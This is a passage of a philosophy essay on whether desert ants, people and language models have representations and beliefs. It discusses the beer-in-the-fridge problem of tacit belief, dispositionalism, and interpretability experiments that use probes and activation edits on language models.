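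In *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, Facchin replies that the absence of a thing doesn't mean that information about it is absent. For example, Benedetta lands at Malpensa airport and wants to see Milan's cathedral, about 60 kilometres away. She has no mental map of the city, but she can follow the signs to the train, ask people, and count three stops on the metro. Facchin argues that surroundings usually provide such information, so Clark and Toribio can't assume it has to be in the head. Facchin does not claim that Benedetta's head contains no representations.

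This reply may work for people in cities, who can follow signs, but a salt pan has none. An ant can use the sky to work out which way is south, but not whether home is to the south. In displacement experiments, researchers can release two ants on the same spot under the same sky, and one will run 8 metres while the other starts searching at once. Since their surroundings are the same, whatever makes them behave differently must be inside the ants.

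An anti-representationalist can accept that there is such a difference and still deny that it represents anything. Some toy cars have a spring that winds up when a child pulls the car backwards. The farther the child pulls the car, the farther it drives forward when released. The spring preserves an effect of the pull after the pull is over, but hardly anyone would say that it represents the starting point. So Clark and Toribio's argument shows at most that the ant needs a lasting inner state. They recognised this limit, since they called the need for representations only "prima facie".

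The ant can use its state in more ways than the toy car, whose spring can only unwind. It can reverse its home vector and follow it back to the food several days later, or switch from one food vector to another. The vector also affects what the ant does when it arrives. Ants that return from farther away, where the sum is less reliable, search a wider area. According to *Context-dependent influence of path integration on nest plume following in desert ants*, the vector can also influence whether an ant follows carbon dioxide drifting from a nest entrance, which matters because the wrong nest is full of hostile ants.

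According to Facchin, some anti-representationalists, the radical enactivists, allow that a process can involve content but deny that any physical thing in the head carries it. The cooling experiments make this position harder to defend for insects. Chilling seems to shrink something in the ant while leaving its direction intact, and the ant then behaves as if home were nearer. We would expect this if the vector had a physical token that could be damaged.

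### Does the ant believe that its nest is there?

If a representation is a state that is about something, can be wrong about it and has a user, the home vector is a good example. It also looks explicit in Dennett's sense, although nobody has yet identified the token. Neither point settles whether the ant believes that its nest is 14 metres to the south-west.

A representationalist with modest standards could say that the ant has this belief, because it has a token with roughly that content and the token guides its behaviour in a way that makes sense if the content is true. Cummins also required that a system can use a belief as a premise and that evidence can count for or against it. The shortcut is a very simple case of using a belief as a premise. Evidence also seems to affect the food vectors, since an ant that searches site A in vain eventually gives up and tries B.

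But the ant is limited in what it can do with its vectors. In one series of experiments, researchers repeatedly moved ants from the feeder to a nearby spot, so that the way home no longer matched the way out. A person would soon learn two routes. The ants adjusted their homeward direction, but their next outward trip shifted by the same angle, and even after dozens of repetitions they didn't learn to treat the two separately. Ants also seem unable to connect a vector with the look of a place. In preliminary tests, ants set down at a familiar feeder showed no sign of working out the way to another one from the view alone, so Voegeli and colleagues hesitate to say that ants have even a map made of vectors.

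Interpretationists face a difficulty here too. Dennett's strategy assumes that a creature believes the truths that matter to it and that its experience has made available. An ant at the entrance to its own nest, surrounded by the right smell and its nestmates, should therefore believe that it is home and go in. Instead, it runs off across the salt. We could say that the ant firmly believes its nest is somewhere else, but then we would have to explain why nothing it smells or sees at the entrance counts against that belief. Biologists have a simpler explanation. The ant keeps going because the sum of its movements hasn't reached zero, and only putting the ant through the nest entrance resets that sum early.

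## A person who knows there is beer in the fridge

The desert ant very probably has a token, but it is doubtful whether it has a belief. With people, we are usually surer of the belief than of the token. Cynthia gets up to fetch a beer because she believes there are a few in the fridge. Nobody doubts that she believes this, or that she believed it an hour ago, when she was thinking about something else. It is much less clear whether anything in her brain carries that content. If she can have the belief without a token for it, we can't fairly require a machine to have one.

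The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) introduces Cynthia in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* to argue against the strong form of representationalism that he attributes to Fodor and Eric Mandelbaum.

### Fodor's theory at full strength

Fodor holds that a belief is a relation to an inner sentence. In the statement of the theory that Chandler quotes, a person has a belief if and only if they stand in such a relation. A desire is a different relation to the same kind of representation, so Cynthia could use the same inner sentence to believe that there is beer in the fridge one day and to wish that there were on another.

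Philosophers often picture these relations as a "belief box" and a "desire box" that hold inner sentences. In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), who defend a theory like Fodor's, warn that the box stands for the way the mind uses a sentence, not for a place in the brain. The sentences themselves may be in many separate stores.

Schwitzgebel calls the strong form "industrial-strength" representationalism and divides it into four theses:

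| Thesis | What it means for Cynthia |
|---|---|
| Presence | In the standard case, she believes there is beer in the fridge only if her mind contains a representation with that content |
| Discreteness | Apart from brief or rare exceptions, the representation is either there or not, and never 23% there |
| Kinematics | She gets up because this representation interacts with her desire for a beer, and their contents (or inner features that go with those contents) determine how they interact |
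| Specificity | Particular representations make her get up, and other closely related ones do not |

This view is worth taking seriously because beliefs seem to cause actions, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that a disposition can't do so by itself. A fragile glass doesn't break until something hits it. Similarly, Cynthia may be disposed all evening to go to the fridge when she wants a beer, but something has to happen in her mind before she stands up. Retrieving a stored sentence would be the right kind of event.

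Beliefs also combine with desires. In *Is There Mental Representation?*, Harman gives the example of Ned, who wants Paul to be in Pittsburgh. Ned believes that Paul will be there if Ned holds a conference there, so Ned comes to want to hold the conference. This explanation works only if Ned's belief has two parts, as an "if" sentence does, one that matches his desire and another that gives him something new to want.

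People can also hold a belief without connecting it with their other beliefs. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Drayson points out in *The fragmented mind* that any two of these beliefs imply that the third is false. Lewis said that different fragments of his system of beliefs came into action in different situations. This is easy to understand if each belief has its own token and the tokens are in separate stores.

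### A billion beliefs about beer

Cynthia also believes that there are fewer than 100 bottles of beer in her fridge. She would say so at once if someone asked, and she would be astonished to find more. For the same reasons, she seems to believe that there are fewer than 101, fewer than 102, and so on without end, and her brain can't have a separate token for each of these beliefs.

Leaving out the large numbers doesn't help much. We can describe the beer's location, price, brand, quantity, container and so on, each more or less exactly. The location might be the refrigerator door, the fridge, the kitchen or the usual place. Schwitzgebel imagines nine such features with ten values each, which gives a billion slightly different beliefs. If Cynthia stored only 1% of them, she would still need ten million tokens to represent the beer.

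Representationalists noticed this problem in the late 1970s and proposed that Cynthia stores a few core beliefs and can swiftly derive the rest. She might store the sentence that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door. She also knows that Lucky Lager is a cheap beer and that whatever is in the door is in the fridge. From these she can derive that there is cheap beer in the fridge, that there are fewer than five bottles of Lucky Lager in the door, and many similar things. The beliefs she can derive this way are tacit in the philosophers' usual sense, not in Dennett's.

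The repair gives up much of the presence thesis, because few beliefs now have their own token. Even the belief that there is beer in the fridge, which anyone would cite to explain Cynthia's trip to the kitchen, may have no token. Fodor allowed for beliefs that a person is merely disposed to form, but according to Chandler he denied that they can explain behaviour. So if a token about Lucky Lager got Cynthia off the couch, the ordinary explanation would be wrong, unless she first derived the sentence about beer. This is an instance of what Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, calls the problem of causal specification. The theory implies that a particular set of representations made her get up, but there seems to be no good reason to pick one set over another.

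### How far does derivation reach?

Harman discussed a similar example. Almost everyone believes that 104 + 3 = 107, but few people represent that sum explicitly. They believe it only implicitly, because it obviously follows from their other beliefs and they can work it out without any real thought.

Harman worried that if people can answer "107" at once without having stored the answer, perhaps all their beliefs consist only of an ability to respond appropriately to questions and situations. The calculator's adder has such an ability for sums, and it stores none of them. Harman was unconvinced by the argument that an implicit belief must at least be a disposition to form an explicit one, because the disposition might simply be to say "107" aloud. He relied instead on the common-sense view that some beliefs are real causes of what people do, but he described this evidence as extremely weak.

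If derived beliefs count as beliefs, representationalists also have to explain why people don't believe far too much. Schwitzgebel's example is that 112 is not divisible by 3. A number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is, and 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. Anyone who knows this rule can quickly work out the answer, but it would be odd to say that they believed it beforehand, when they were only disposed to come to believe it.

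Yet working out 104 + 3 also takes a little arithmetic, and most of us would say that people already believe the answer. The two cases seem to differ in degree. Harman accepts this in *Change in view* (2008), where explicit belief is all-or-nothing for the purposes of reasoning, but implicit belief depends on how easily and automatically someone can infer a thing. This sensible answer resembles Kirsh's measure of explicitness. But if most of Cynthia's beliefs are derived, whether she believes something is often a matter of degree, and the discreteness thesis applies only to the few sentences she stores.

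Contradictions cause more trouble, because in standard logic everything follows from them. Suppose Cynthia has stored both that the corner shop closes at nine and that it doesn't. She could then prove that the moon is made of cheese by supposing that it isn't, noticing that her beliefs contain a contradiction, and rejecting the supposition. The proof takes only seconds, so on the repaired theory she seems to believe this.

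Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think people often hold contradictory beliefs but keep them in separate stores, as Lewis did, so the proof could not start. A simpler reply is that nobody reasons this way, and Cynthia's derived beliefs should include only what she would actually infer. That seems right, but it means nearly everything she believes depends partly on her dispositions to infer, so representationalists have to borrow from the rival theory.

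Schwitzgebel also doubts that any test could separate core beliefs from derived ones. Cynthia may have stored a sentence about beer and derived one about Lucky Lager, or the reverse, or stored both, or derived both from something else. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest measuring response times, since inference takes longer than retrieval, other things being equal. Someone who has stored the sentence "There are eight planets" should confirm it faster than the claim that there are fewer than 127.

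But other things often aren't equal. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum admit that recalling an old password may take longer than judging whether there are more atoms in the universe than presidents named Bush, a question hardly anyone has considered. Schwitzgebel adds that some questions also take longer to understand than others. Response times might still reveal differences between carefully matched sets of questions, but they are unlikely to show which sentence about beer Cynthia has stored.

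He concludes that the distinction is fake, which goes too far. Cynthia might have stored one sentence and not the other even if we couldn't find out, just as we couldn't tell the adder from the table machine by their sums. The lack of a test is a reason not to assume a difference, but it doesn't show that there isn't one.

### Evidence for inner sentences

The problem of tacit belief shows that most beliefs have no stored representation of their own. Some still might, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue from experiments that people store beliefs in a sentence-like form.

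In one experiment, two groups of people sort playing cards. The group told to make a pile of spades and clubs is fast and makes few mistakes. The group told to make a pile of cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts is slower and makes more mistakes, although the same cards belong in the pile. Representationalists explain the difference by saying that the second group has a mental representation containing two negations. On this account, when people in that group see a spade, they first recognise it as a spade and then have to convert this into "not a diamond and not a heart". A dispositionalist can say that the two groups have different dispositions to sort cards, but this restates the result without explaining it.

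In another experiment, on inference, participants read a sentence such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8", and the experimenters then flash a 3 too briefly for them to notice. This makes them quicker to respond to an 8, but flashing an 8 doesn't make them quicker to respond to a 3. If the sentence had merely linked the two numbers in their minds, we would expect the effect to work in both directions, so their minds seem to be using the "if…then" structure.

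These results are good evidence that people use sentence-like representations in some tasks. But in both experiments, the participants had just received the sentence and were keeping it in mind. It would be much less surprising for people to hold such a sentence briefly in roughly its original form than for Cynthia to keep one about her fridge for days. She may have learned about the beer by putting it there, without any sentence.

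Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also cite research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict. In a classic study from 1959, participants spent time on an extremely boring task, turning knobs, and then told the next participants that it had been fun. Some received $20 for this lie and others $1. Afterwards, those who had received $1 said they had enjoyed the task more. The usual explanation is that $20 seemed a good enough reason to lie, while those who had lied for $1 reconciled the lie with their belief that they were good people by coming to believe that the task had been fun. If this is right, beliefs can change one another without the person noticing, which suggests that they are real inner states, though it gives little evidence about whether those states resemble sentences.

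Some representationalists don't think all beliefs are stored as sentences. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that people store beliefs in several formats. You can recognise a friend's face even though any description you could give would also fit many strangers, so your belief about what they look like is probably more like an image. Other beliefs may resemble maps, or preserve what rosemary smells like.

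Cynthia might have something like a picture of the bottles in the refrigerator door. This would make the billion beliefs less of a problem, because one picture could help her answer many questions about where the beer is and roughly how much there is. The picture would be a token that caused her to get up, as Fodor wanted, but no single sentence would state exactly what it represented. "There is beer in the fridge" would be one of many fair descriptions.

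### Dispositions instead of tokens

Schwitzgebel is a dispositionalist. In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), he counts dispositions to act, feel and draw conclusions toward belief. Cynthia goes to the fridge when she wants a beer, is surprised if she finds none, and is ready to conclude that there is beer in the house.

This theory can account for the billion beliefs. Cynthia has one complicated pattern of dispositions that many different reports describe more or less well. The theory also handles cases in which the pattern is incomplete. For example, a man reads in an email that a bridge is closed and complains to his wife about it, but the next morning he drives towards the bridge as usual. Schwitzgebel would say that the man only partly matches the pattern for believing that the bridge is closed, and that there is nothing more to find out about whether he believes it.

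Representationalists think there is more to find out. According to Moore and Botterill, the man may have stored the news but failed to retrieve it while half asleep, so that an old belief or habit took over. This explains why he might suddenly remember the email when he sees the river. They distinguish his case from that of someone slowly forgetting an old friend's name, who may still have it stored but find it harder and harder to retrieve.

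Moore and Botterill also object that no belief leads to particular behaviour by itself. Socrates drank the hemlock although he believed that it would kill him, and someone who hates alcohol might pour the beer in the fridge down the sink. Schwitzgebel answers that the dispositions hold only if other things are equal. A hot-tempered person, for example, may stay calm in front of someone stern. But this answer works best for beliefs about things like beer, which many people want. People have no typical way of acting on the belief that it is 6.30 in the morning, since one person goes back to sleep and another rushes to catch a train. Schwitzgebel can point out that both would draw similar conclusions, for instance that a seven o'clock train hasn't left yet. This reply is fair, but it makes the belief depend less on what people do and more on how they reason.

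The main difficulty for dispositionalism is to explain why the dispositions change together. Suppose Cynthia's roommate calls and says, "I drank the last bottle of beer this afternoon." Cynthia will now stay on the couch, answer "no" if someone asks whether there is beer, and won't be surprised to find the shelf empty. She may also decide to stop at the shop tomorrow. The call changes all these dispositions at once, along with many that she will never have occasion to show. A list of dispositions doesn't explain why they change together, but a change to a single token does, if the processes behind them all use that token.

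In *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022), Schwitzgebel replies by comparing belief to personality. Something inside extraverts explains why they behave as they do, but it would be silly to insist that they have an inner switch set to "E". He thinks that something inside Cynthia likewise explains her dispositions, and that we shouldn't define belief by a simplistic guess about what that something is.

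The comparison doesn't quite work, because hearing one sentence doesn't turn anyone into an introvert. Cynthia's dispositions change suddenly, and the changes all make sense given what she has heard. This is good evidence that the dispositions have a common source, but much weaker evidence that the source is an inner sentence, since a picture or a state spread over many connections between neurons could have the same effect.

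Schwitzgebel can accept a common source, because his theory is neutral about what underlies the dispositions. He argues that if representationalists count anything that produces the right pattern of dispositions as a stored representation, they agree with him and merely use misleading language. If they require something more specific, he says, they need evidence that people have it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that when representations explain how beliefs behave, a theory of belief should include the claim that beliefs involve representations.

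Crane and Farkas (2026), in *Lack of Attitude*, reject both theories. They think belief reports are useful models of a person's unconscious dispositions and don't pick out robust, lasting states. This would explain why so many different reports about Cynthia seem equally good, since several simplified models can fit the same dispositions. But we would still need to explain why one phone call changes so much.

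### What we can fairly ask of a machine

If Cynthia doesn't need a separate token for each thing she believes, neither does a machine. If an engineer searches a household robot's memory for the sentence "there is beer in the fridge" and doesn't find it, the robot may still have the belief, since a similar search of Cynthia's brain might fail too.

We can fairly expect the robot's dispositions to change together, as Cynthia's do. If someone tells it that the beer is gone, it should give a different answer about the beer, stop offering to fetch one, and take the news into account when it writes the shopping list. If only its answer changes, it has a much weaker claim to the belief. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich treats this integration with other inferences as one of two features that separate beliefs from the other inner states that help produce them. For example, an early stage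 of vision may register differences between the images in Cynthia's two eyes, but she can't use this information to plan a shopping trip.

Stich's other feature, access to consciousness, is harder to apply because we have no agreed way to check whether a machine has it. Schwitzgebel's version of dispositionalism also includes feelings, so a robot that felt nothing on opening an empty fridge would match only part of the pattern, however well it behaved. Requiring consciousness isn't unfair in the way that requiring a billion tokens would be, because people are conscious. But someone who cares only about what the robot will do and infer can reasonably leave that requirement out.

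If we want the belief to explain the robot's behaviour and not just predict it, we can also require a token. This token should store the information about the beer, and the processes that control the robot's speech, movements and shopping list should all depend on it. The token could be a picture or a pattern spread across the whole memory, and it could support thousands of belief reports without matching any of them word for word.

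## A language model and the statement that Paris is in France

Engineers can read every number in a language model and change any of them to see what happens, whereas nobody can look inside Cynthia's head and read off what she has stored about her fridge. A chatbot asked where Paris is answers that it is in France, and it may also plan a train journey there or correct a user who puts the city in Belgium. Because engineers have this access, we should be able to find out whether something inside the model carries the content that Paris is in France, and whether anything else in the model uses it.

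### What the numbers are

A language model predicts how a text will continue. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe what happens when it receives the words "New Orleans is in". The model turns each word into a long list of numbers, and these lists pass through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention copies information from earlier words into the lists for later ones, and a small neural network then transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the model uses the list for the final word to give every possible next word a probability. A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. (Engineers call the pieces of text "tokens". Here, a token is still a physical item that carries a content.)

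The numbers in these lists are the model's activations. They exist only while the model is processing a text, and a different text produces different ones. The weights are the numbers that determine how each layer transforms the lists. During training, the model predicts the next word in a vast number of passages, and after each attempt a program adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more probable. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, whatever text the model is processing.

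The token could be either a pattern of activations or the model's weights. A pattern of activations is like a chess program's token for the current position, because it arises during the computation and later steps use it. Its user would be the later layers. But activations disappear when the conversation ends. If the model believes that Paris is in France while nobody is talking to it, the weights must hold that belief, and it is harder to say what their user would be.

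### Is the fact stored or executed?

One could argue that the weights hold no facts. A layer multiplies the incoming activations by its weights and adds up the results. No part of the model looks up a weight and draws a conclusion from it, just as CHESS never looked up the line about the queen. On this view, the weights are a huge number of rules that the model executes, which make "Paris is in" lead to "France". The model has no explicit representation that Paris is in France until a prompt produces one.

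A 2023 experiment supports this. Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained language models on made-up statements, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. When asked who had composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models failed to answer correctly. A person who had memorised the statement could use it in either direction, and so can a language model if the statement is in its prompt. But training seems to have given these models something more like FIXIT's expert rule, which works only when its condition is met. Here the rule would be to continue with the name of the piece if the text mentions Hawthorne.

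Other evidence suggests that the weights are more like the calculator's lookup table. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues changed a small part of a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change affected various sentences about the tower but left most other facts unchanged, much as changing one cell of the table spoiled only one sum. Some researchers think the small network in each layer works somewhat like such a table. In their view, some of its weights respond to a particular pattern of activations, such as the one for the Eiffel Tower, and others then add an associated pattern, such as the one for Paris.

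But the same weights help to store many facts, whereas a cell in a table stores one, so by Steiner's definition none of the facts in the weights is explicit. The same is probably true of most of what Cynthia knows while she is thinking about something else, since her brain seems to keep it in the strengths of connections between neurons. If this meant that the weights don't store the facts, a representationalist would also have to say that Cynthia stops believing there is beer in the fridge whenever her mind wanders. It seems better to say that the weights store the fact about Paris in a form that the model can use only in certain ways, and that processing a suitable text produces an explicit token of it.

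A model can fail to use information it has stored, much as the man did when he drove towards the closed bridge. Asked for a politician born in New York, a model might name one who was born in Chicago, yet correctly answer "Chicago" when asked about her birthplace in a new conversation. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) examines when models take back such answers. It estimates from a model's activations whether the model "momentarily" believed its own answer, and finds that this momentary belief often conflicted with the knowledge in the model's weights. Changing the activations to strengthen or weaken the belief also changed whether the model took the answer back.

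### Reading activations with a probe

To find a content in a model's activations, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier separate from the model. If they want to detect truth, they give the model many true and false statements and record its activations at one layer after the last word of each. The most common kind of probe then calculates

probability = sigmoid(**w** · **h** + *b*)

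Here **h** is the list of activations, **w** is a list of numbers of the same length, and *b* is a constant. The product **w** · **h** is the sum of each activation multiplied by the corresponding number in **w**. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number *x* into a number between 0 and 1. Training the probe means finding values of **w** and *b* that give true statements a probability near 1 and false ones a probability near 0.

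Suppose a model had only three activations at this layer, and training produced **w** = (4, −2, 1) and *b* = −1. If "Paris is in France" produces the activations (0.9, 0.1, 0.4), the total is 3.6 − 0.2 + 0.4 − 1 = 2.8, and the probability is about 0.94. If "Paris is in Belgium" produces (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), the total is −1.5, and the probability is about 0.18.

We can picture **w** as an arrow that points from false statements towards true ones. Researchers can also find such an arrow by averaging activations. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives the example of a three-neuron AI whose activations average (0.8, 0, 0.35) when it processes text about cats. The arrow from (0, 0, 0) to this point is the direction for cats. One neuron can contribute to many such directions. In another of the guide's examples, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean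 a cat, neurons 1 and 3 a chair, and neurons 2 and 3 bread. Steiner's definition allows for this overlap.

Individual neurons may be more specialised than researchers once thought. According to *I Can See Everything*, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire estimated in 2026 that roughly 90% of the "neuron poles" in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job. This would make some tokens easier to locate, but it wouldn't show what the model uses them for.

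Researchers prefer simple probes because a complicated one could work out the answer itself. A large enough probe might learn some geography from its training examples and then judge the statement about Paris correctly as long as the activations preserved the words. A probe that can only multiply and add is much less able to do this. If it succeeds on new examples, the information was probably already in the activations, in a form that takes little computation to extract by Kirsh's measure.

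Even then, a probe may be reading something other than what the researchers intended. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) shows how to guard against this. The researchers gave ordinary language models long sequences of symbols generated by simple machines that move at random between hidden states. Someone who sees only the symbols can't be sure which state the machine is in, but can work out a probability for each one. Mathematicians call this set of probabilities a belief state. The researchers trained linear probes to recover the belief state from the activations at 1,000 positions in a sequence, then tested them on 4,000 others.

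A model that predicts the next symbol must carry information about how likely each symbol is, and a probe might pick up only that. So the researchers calculated how much better a probe should do if the activations also contained the full belief state. Across 40 machines, the measured improvement followed the calculated one. For one machine, the symbol probabilities and the belief state are equivalent for a linear probe, and there the researchers found no improvement, as expected. A belief state in this sense is more like the ant's running sum than an ordinary belief, but the models evidently keep track of something they never receive directly.

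A probe also can't show that the model uses the information. Webb's robot cricket had a neuron whose firing rate closely matched the robot's preferences, but nothing in the robot used that rate. To test whether a model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations. In the three-number example, adding 0.2 × **w** to the activations for "Paris is in Belgium" gives (1.0, 0.3, 0.3), and the probe's probability rises from 0.18 to 0.94. The formula guarantees that rise, so researchers still have to check whether the model now also treats the statement as true.

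### A network that learned Othello

The best-known early test of this kind used the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In work first released in 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network of the same type as a language model on 20 million randomly generated games, each written as a list of squares in the order of play. They didn't give the network the rules or show it a board, but it learned to continue games with only about one illegal move in 10,000.

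To test whether the network kept track of the discs or had only learned statistical patterns in the lists, the researchers trained probes to read the colour of each square from the network's activations. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong. Slightly more complex probes got only 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% for the same method on an untrained network. So the low error rate depended partly on what the network had learned in training.

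The researchers then edited the activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. The network's predicted moves then fit the altered board. This worked even for arrangements of discs that no legal game could produce, so the predictions couldn't have come from similar games it had memorised. The edit reduced the average difference between the network's predictions and the legal moves on the altered board from about 2.6 squares to about 0.1.

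Neel Nanda later found why the linear probes had failed. The network records each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. When he trained linear probes to tell the current player's discs from the opponent's, they worked well. A search for a token can therefore fail because the researchers are looking for the wrong content.

There is a good case that the Othello network represents the board explicitly. Its activations encode the positions of the discs, later layers use these activations to choose a move, and editing them can make them misrepresent the board. Fodor would have expected this of any machine that plays a board game. Truth is harder to find in a network's activations than the position of a disc, because true statements usually have many other things in common.

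### The trouble with "not"

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a probe on a model's activations for simple true and false statements, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". The probe did very well on their test statements. Collin Burns and colleagues had found a way to train a probe without labeling the statements as true or false. The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested both methods on the model LLaMA 30b in *Still no lie detector for language models* (2025).

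They noticed that Azaria and Mitchell's statements contained no negations, so they added some, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Herrmann and Levinstein recount that the probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method. Guessing would get about half right. The probes did this badly even after training on other statements with negations. The probes may have learned to detect something like whether words belong together, which "Paris", "capital" and "France" do just as well in the negated sentence.

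Burns and colleagues started from the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. For a statement with probability *p*⁺ and its negation with probability *p*⁻, their method looks for a probe that makes this quantity small:

(*p*⁺ + *p*⁻ − 1)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second discourages the probe from giving both statements a probability of 0.5. A probe that gives "Paris is in France" 0.9 and its negation 0.1 scores 0 + 0.1² = 0.01, which is close to the best possible score of 0.

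But a probe that detected only the word "not" would do even better. It could give every plain statement a probability of 0 and every negated one a probability of 1, which scores exactly 0. Burns and colleagues tried to remove this signal by subtracting the average activations of each group. But many other properties also fit the formula. For example, a statement and its negation can't both be what most people in the West believe, or what a reader could easily confirm online. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method was fragile too. *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, their summary for a general audience, adds that even a probe that generalised better would face such conceptual problems.

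Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether language models have beliefs. Some critics had argued that a model can't really know anything because all it does is predict the next word, which Herrmann and Levinstein say confuses what training rewards with how the model achieves it. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for having descendants, and we still came to track the truth about many things because doing so helped. Likewise, a model that keeps track of which statements are true may predict text better. We have to find out by experiment whether models do this.

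### Four tests for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four criteria for calling a representation in a language model belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree. The criteria apply to an internal representation that marks a statement as true or false and helps determine what the model writes.

A representation is accurate if it is right about most of the things we would expect the model to know. It should mark "Paris is in France" as true, but we can't test it on "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", because experts disagree about that. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model does so well. They considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the training data, but thought this would be much harder to check. But a model trained entirely on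 books that put Paris in Belgium could have a perfectly good representation of that falsehood, and a test of accuracy would count against it. They acknowledge in a footnote that reasonableness might suit such unusual models better.

A coherent representation has to be consistent across logically related statements. If it marks "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" as true, it should also mark the two joined by "and" as true. It should mark "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" as either both true or both false. The probes that failed on negations also failed on coherence.

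Uniformity requires the same method of reading a model's beliefs to work for different subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction for truth could differ even between statements that a city is in a certain country and statements that it isn't. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this as weak evidence against uniformity. They also admit that they want uniformity partly for practical reasons, since researchers can only check a model's beliefs on new subjects if they know where to look. Engineers therefore have good reason to hope for uniformity, but this practical need is a poor reason to deny that a model without it has beliefs. People may store some beliefs as sentences and others as pictures, and we still count both as beliefs.

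One criterion, familiar from the governor and the robot cricket, is whether the model uses the representation. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine someone asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. The model normally recommends the umbrella. If researchers edit its activations so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, and it then recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that it was using that representation. In a simpler test, Marks and Tegmark asked models whether statements were true or false, reversed what seemed to be the markers of truth, and checked how the probabilities of the answers "True" and "False" changed.

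The umbrella test is more demanding than theirs. A marker that only determines whether the model writes "True" could work like the switch in a thermostat, but to recommend a newspaper, the model must combine the altered fact with the rain and the user's wish to stay dry. This is close to what Cummins meant by using a belief as a premise.

In July 2026, Mendozza and Søgaard applied all four criteria in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. They trained linear probes, with controls, on the activations that language models pass from layer to layer. They also trained probes on single attention heads, the separate units that carry out a model's attention. Large models were strongly sensitive to truth, and pushing the activations along the direction a probe had found reliably changed the models' behavior. Coherence was only moderate. The directions became consistent across subjects when the researchers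 trained the probes on varied data. The results were particularly encouraging for single heads.

These results are much better than those of the early probes, which suggests that the early failures were due more to the probes than to the models. Training a probe on many subjects selects a direction that works for all of them. The uniformity result therefore shows that a common direction exists, but a model might also rely on separate ones. Moderate coherence is a limitation because if a model marks a statement as true but doesn't reliably mark its negation as false, it is unclear what the model takes to be the case. Mendozza and Søgaard say their results fit some standard accounts of belief, including minimal functionalism, which requires only that a state play a few basic parts of belief's role. Someone who demands more logical consistency could disagree, though people would also fail a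 strict version of that demand.

### Paris against New York

The models in these tests mostly judged one statement at a time. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, studied what happens inside a model when two answers compete. For example, they might tell the model that, according to an encyclopedia, the capital of France is New York, then ask it for the capital. The model reasons in writing before giving a final answer, and it produces a new list of activations at every layer for each word it writes.

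The researchers took each of these lists and inserted it into a separate run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the resulting text mentioned Paris, that list scored 1 for Paris, and otherwise 0. They called the average score belief dominance:

BD = (1 / (*n* × *L*)) Σ *ψ*

Here *n* is the number of steps in the written reasoning, *L* is the number of layers, and *ψ* is the score of each list. Suppose a model has five layers and writes ten words, which makes 50 lists. If 20 of them lead to text about Paris and 5 to text about New York, Paris has a dominance of 0.4 and New York 0.1, a difference of 0.3.

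In experiments with Llama-3 70B and Gemma-3 27B, this difference changed when the researchers attributed the false claim to a different source or told the model whose knowledge to trust. The difference also predicted the final answer. Amplifying one of the two candidates in the activations steered the answer towards it in 66.7 to 85.4% of cases. In a further test, models given examples often did much better than chance at predicting which of their own internal candidates was dominant.

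These experiments show that the activations help cause the answer, but it is less clear that they measure belief. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief as a representation of a concept that emerges in response to an input, but the concept of Paris isn't the claim that Paris is the capital of France. If Ana had written only "milk" in her note, Ben wouldn't have known whether to buy some or stop buying it. Similarly, the concept of Paris could appear in a model's activations because the model is about to reject Paris as the answer. The researchers average over all of the reasoning partly to reduce the effect of such passing mentions, but the average still counts appearances of a concept, not what the model takes to be true of it.

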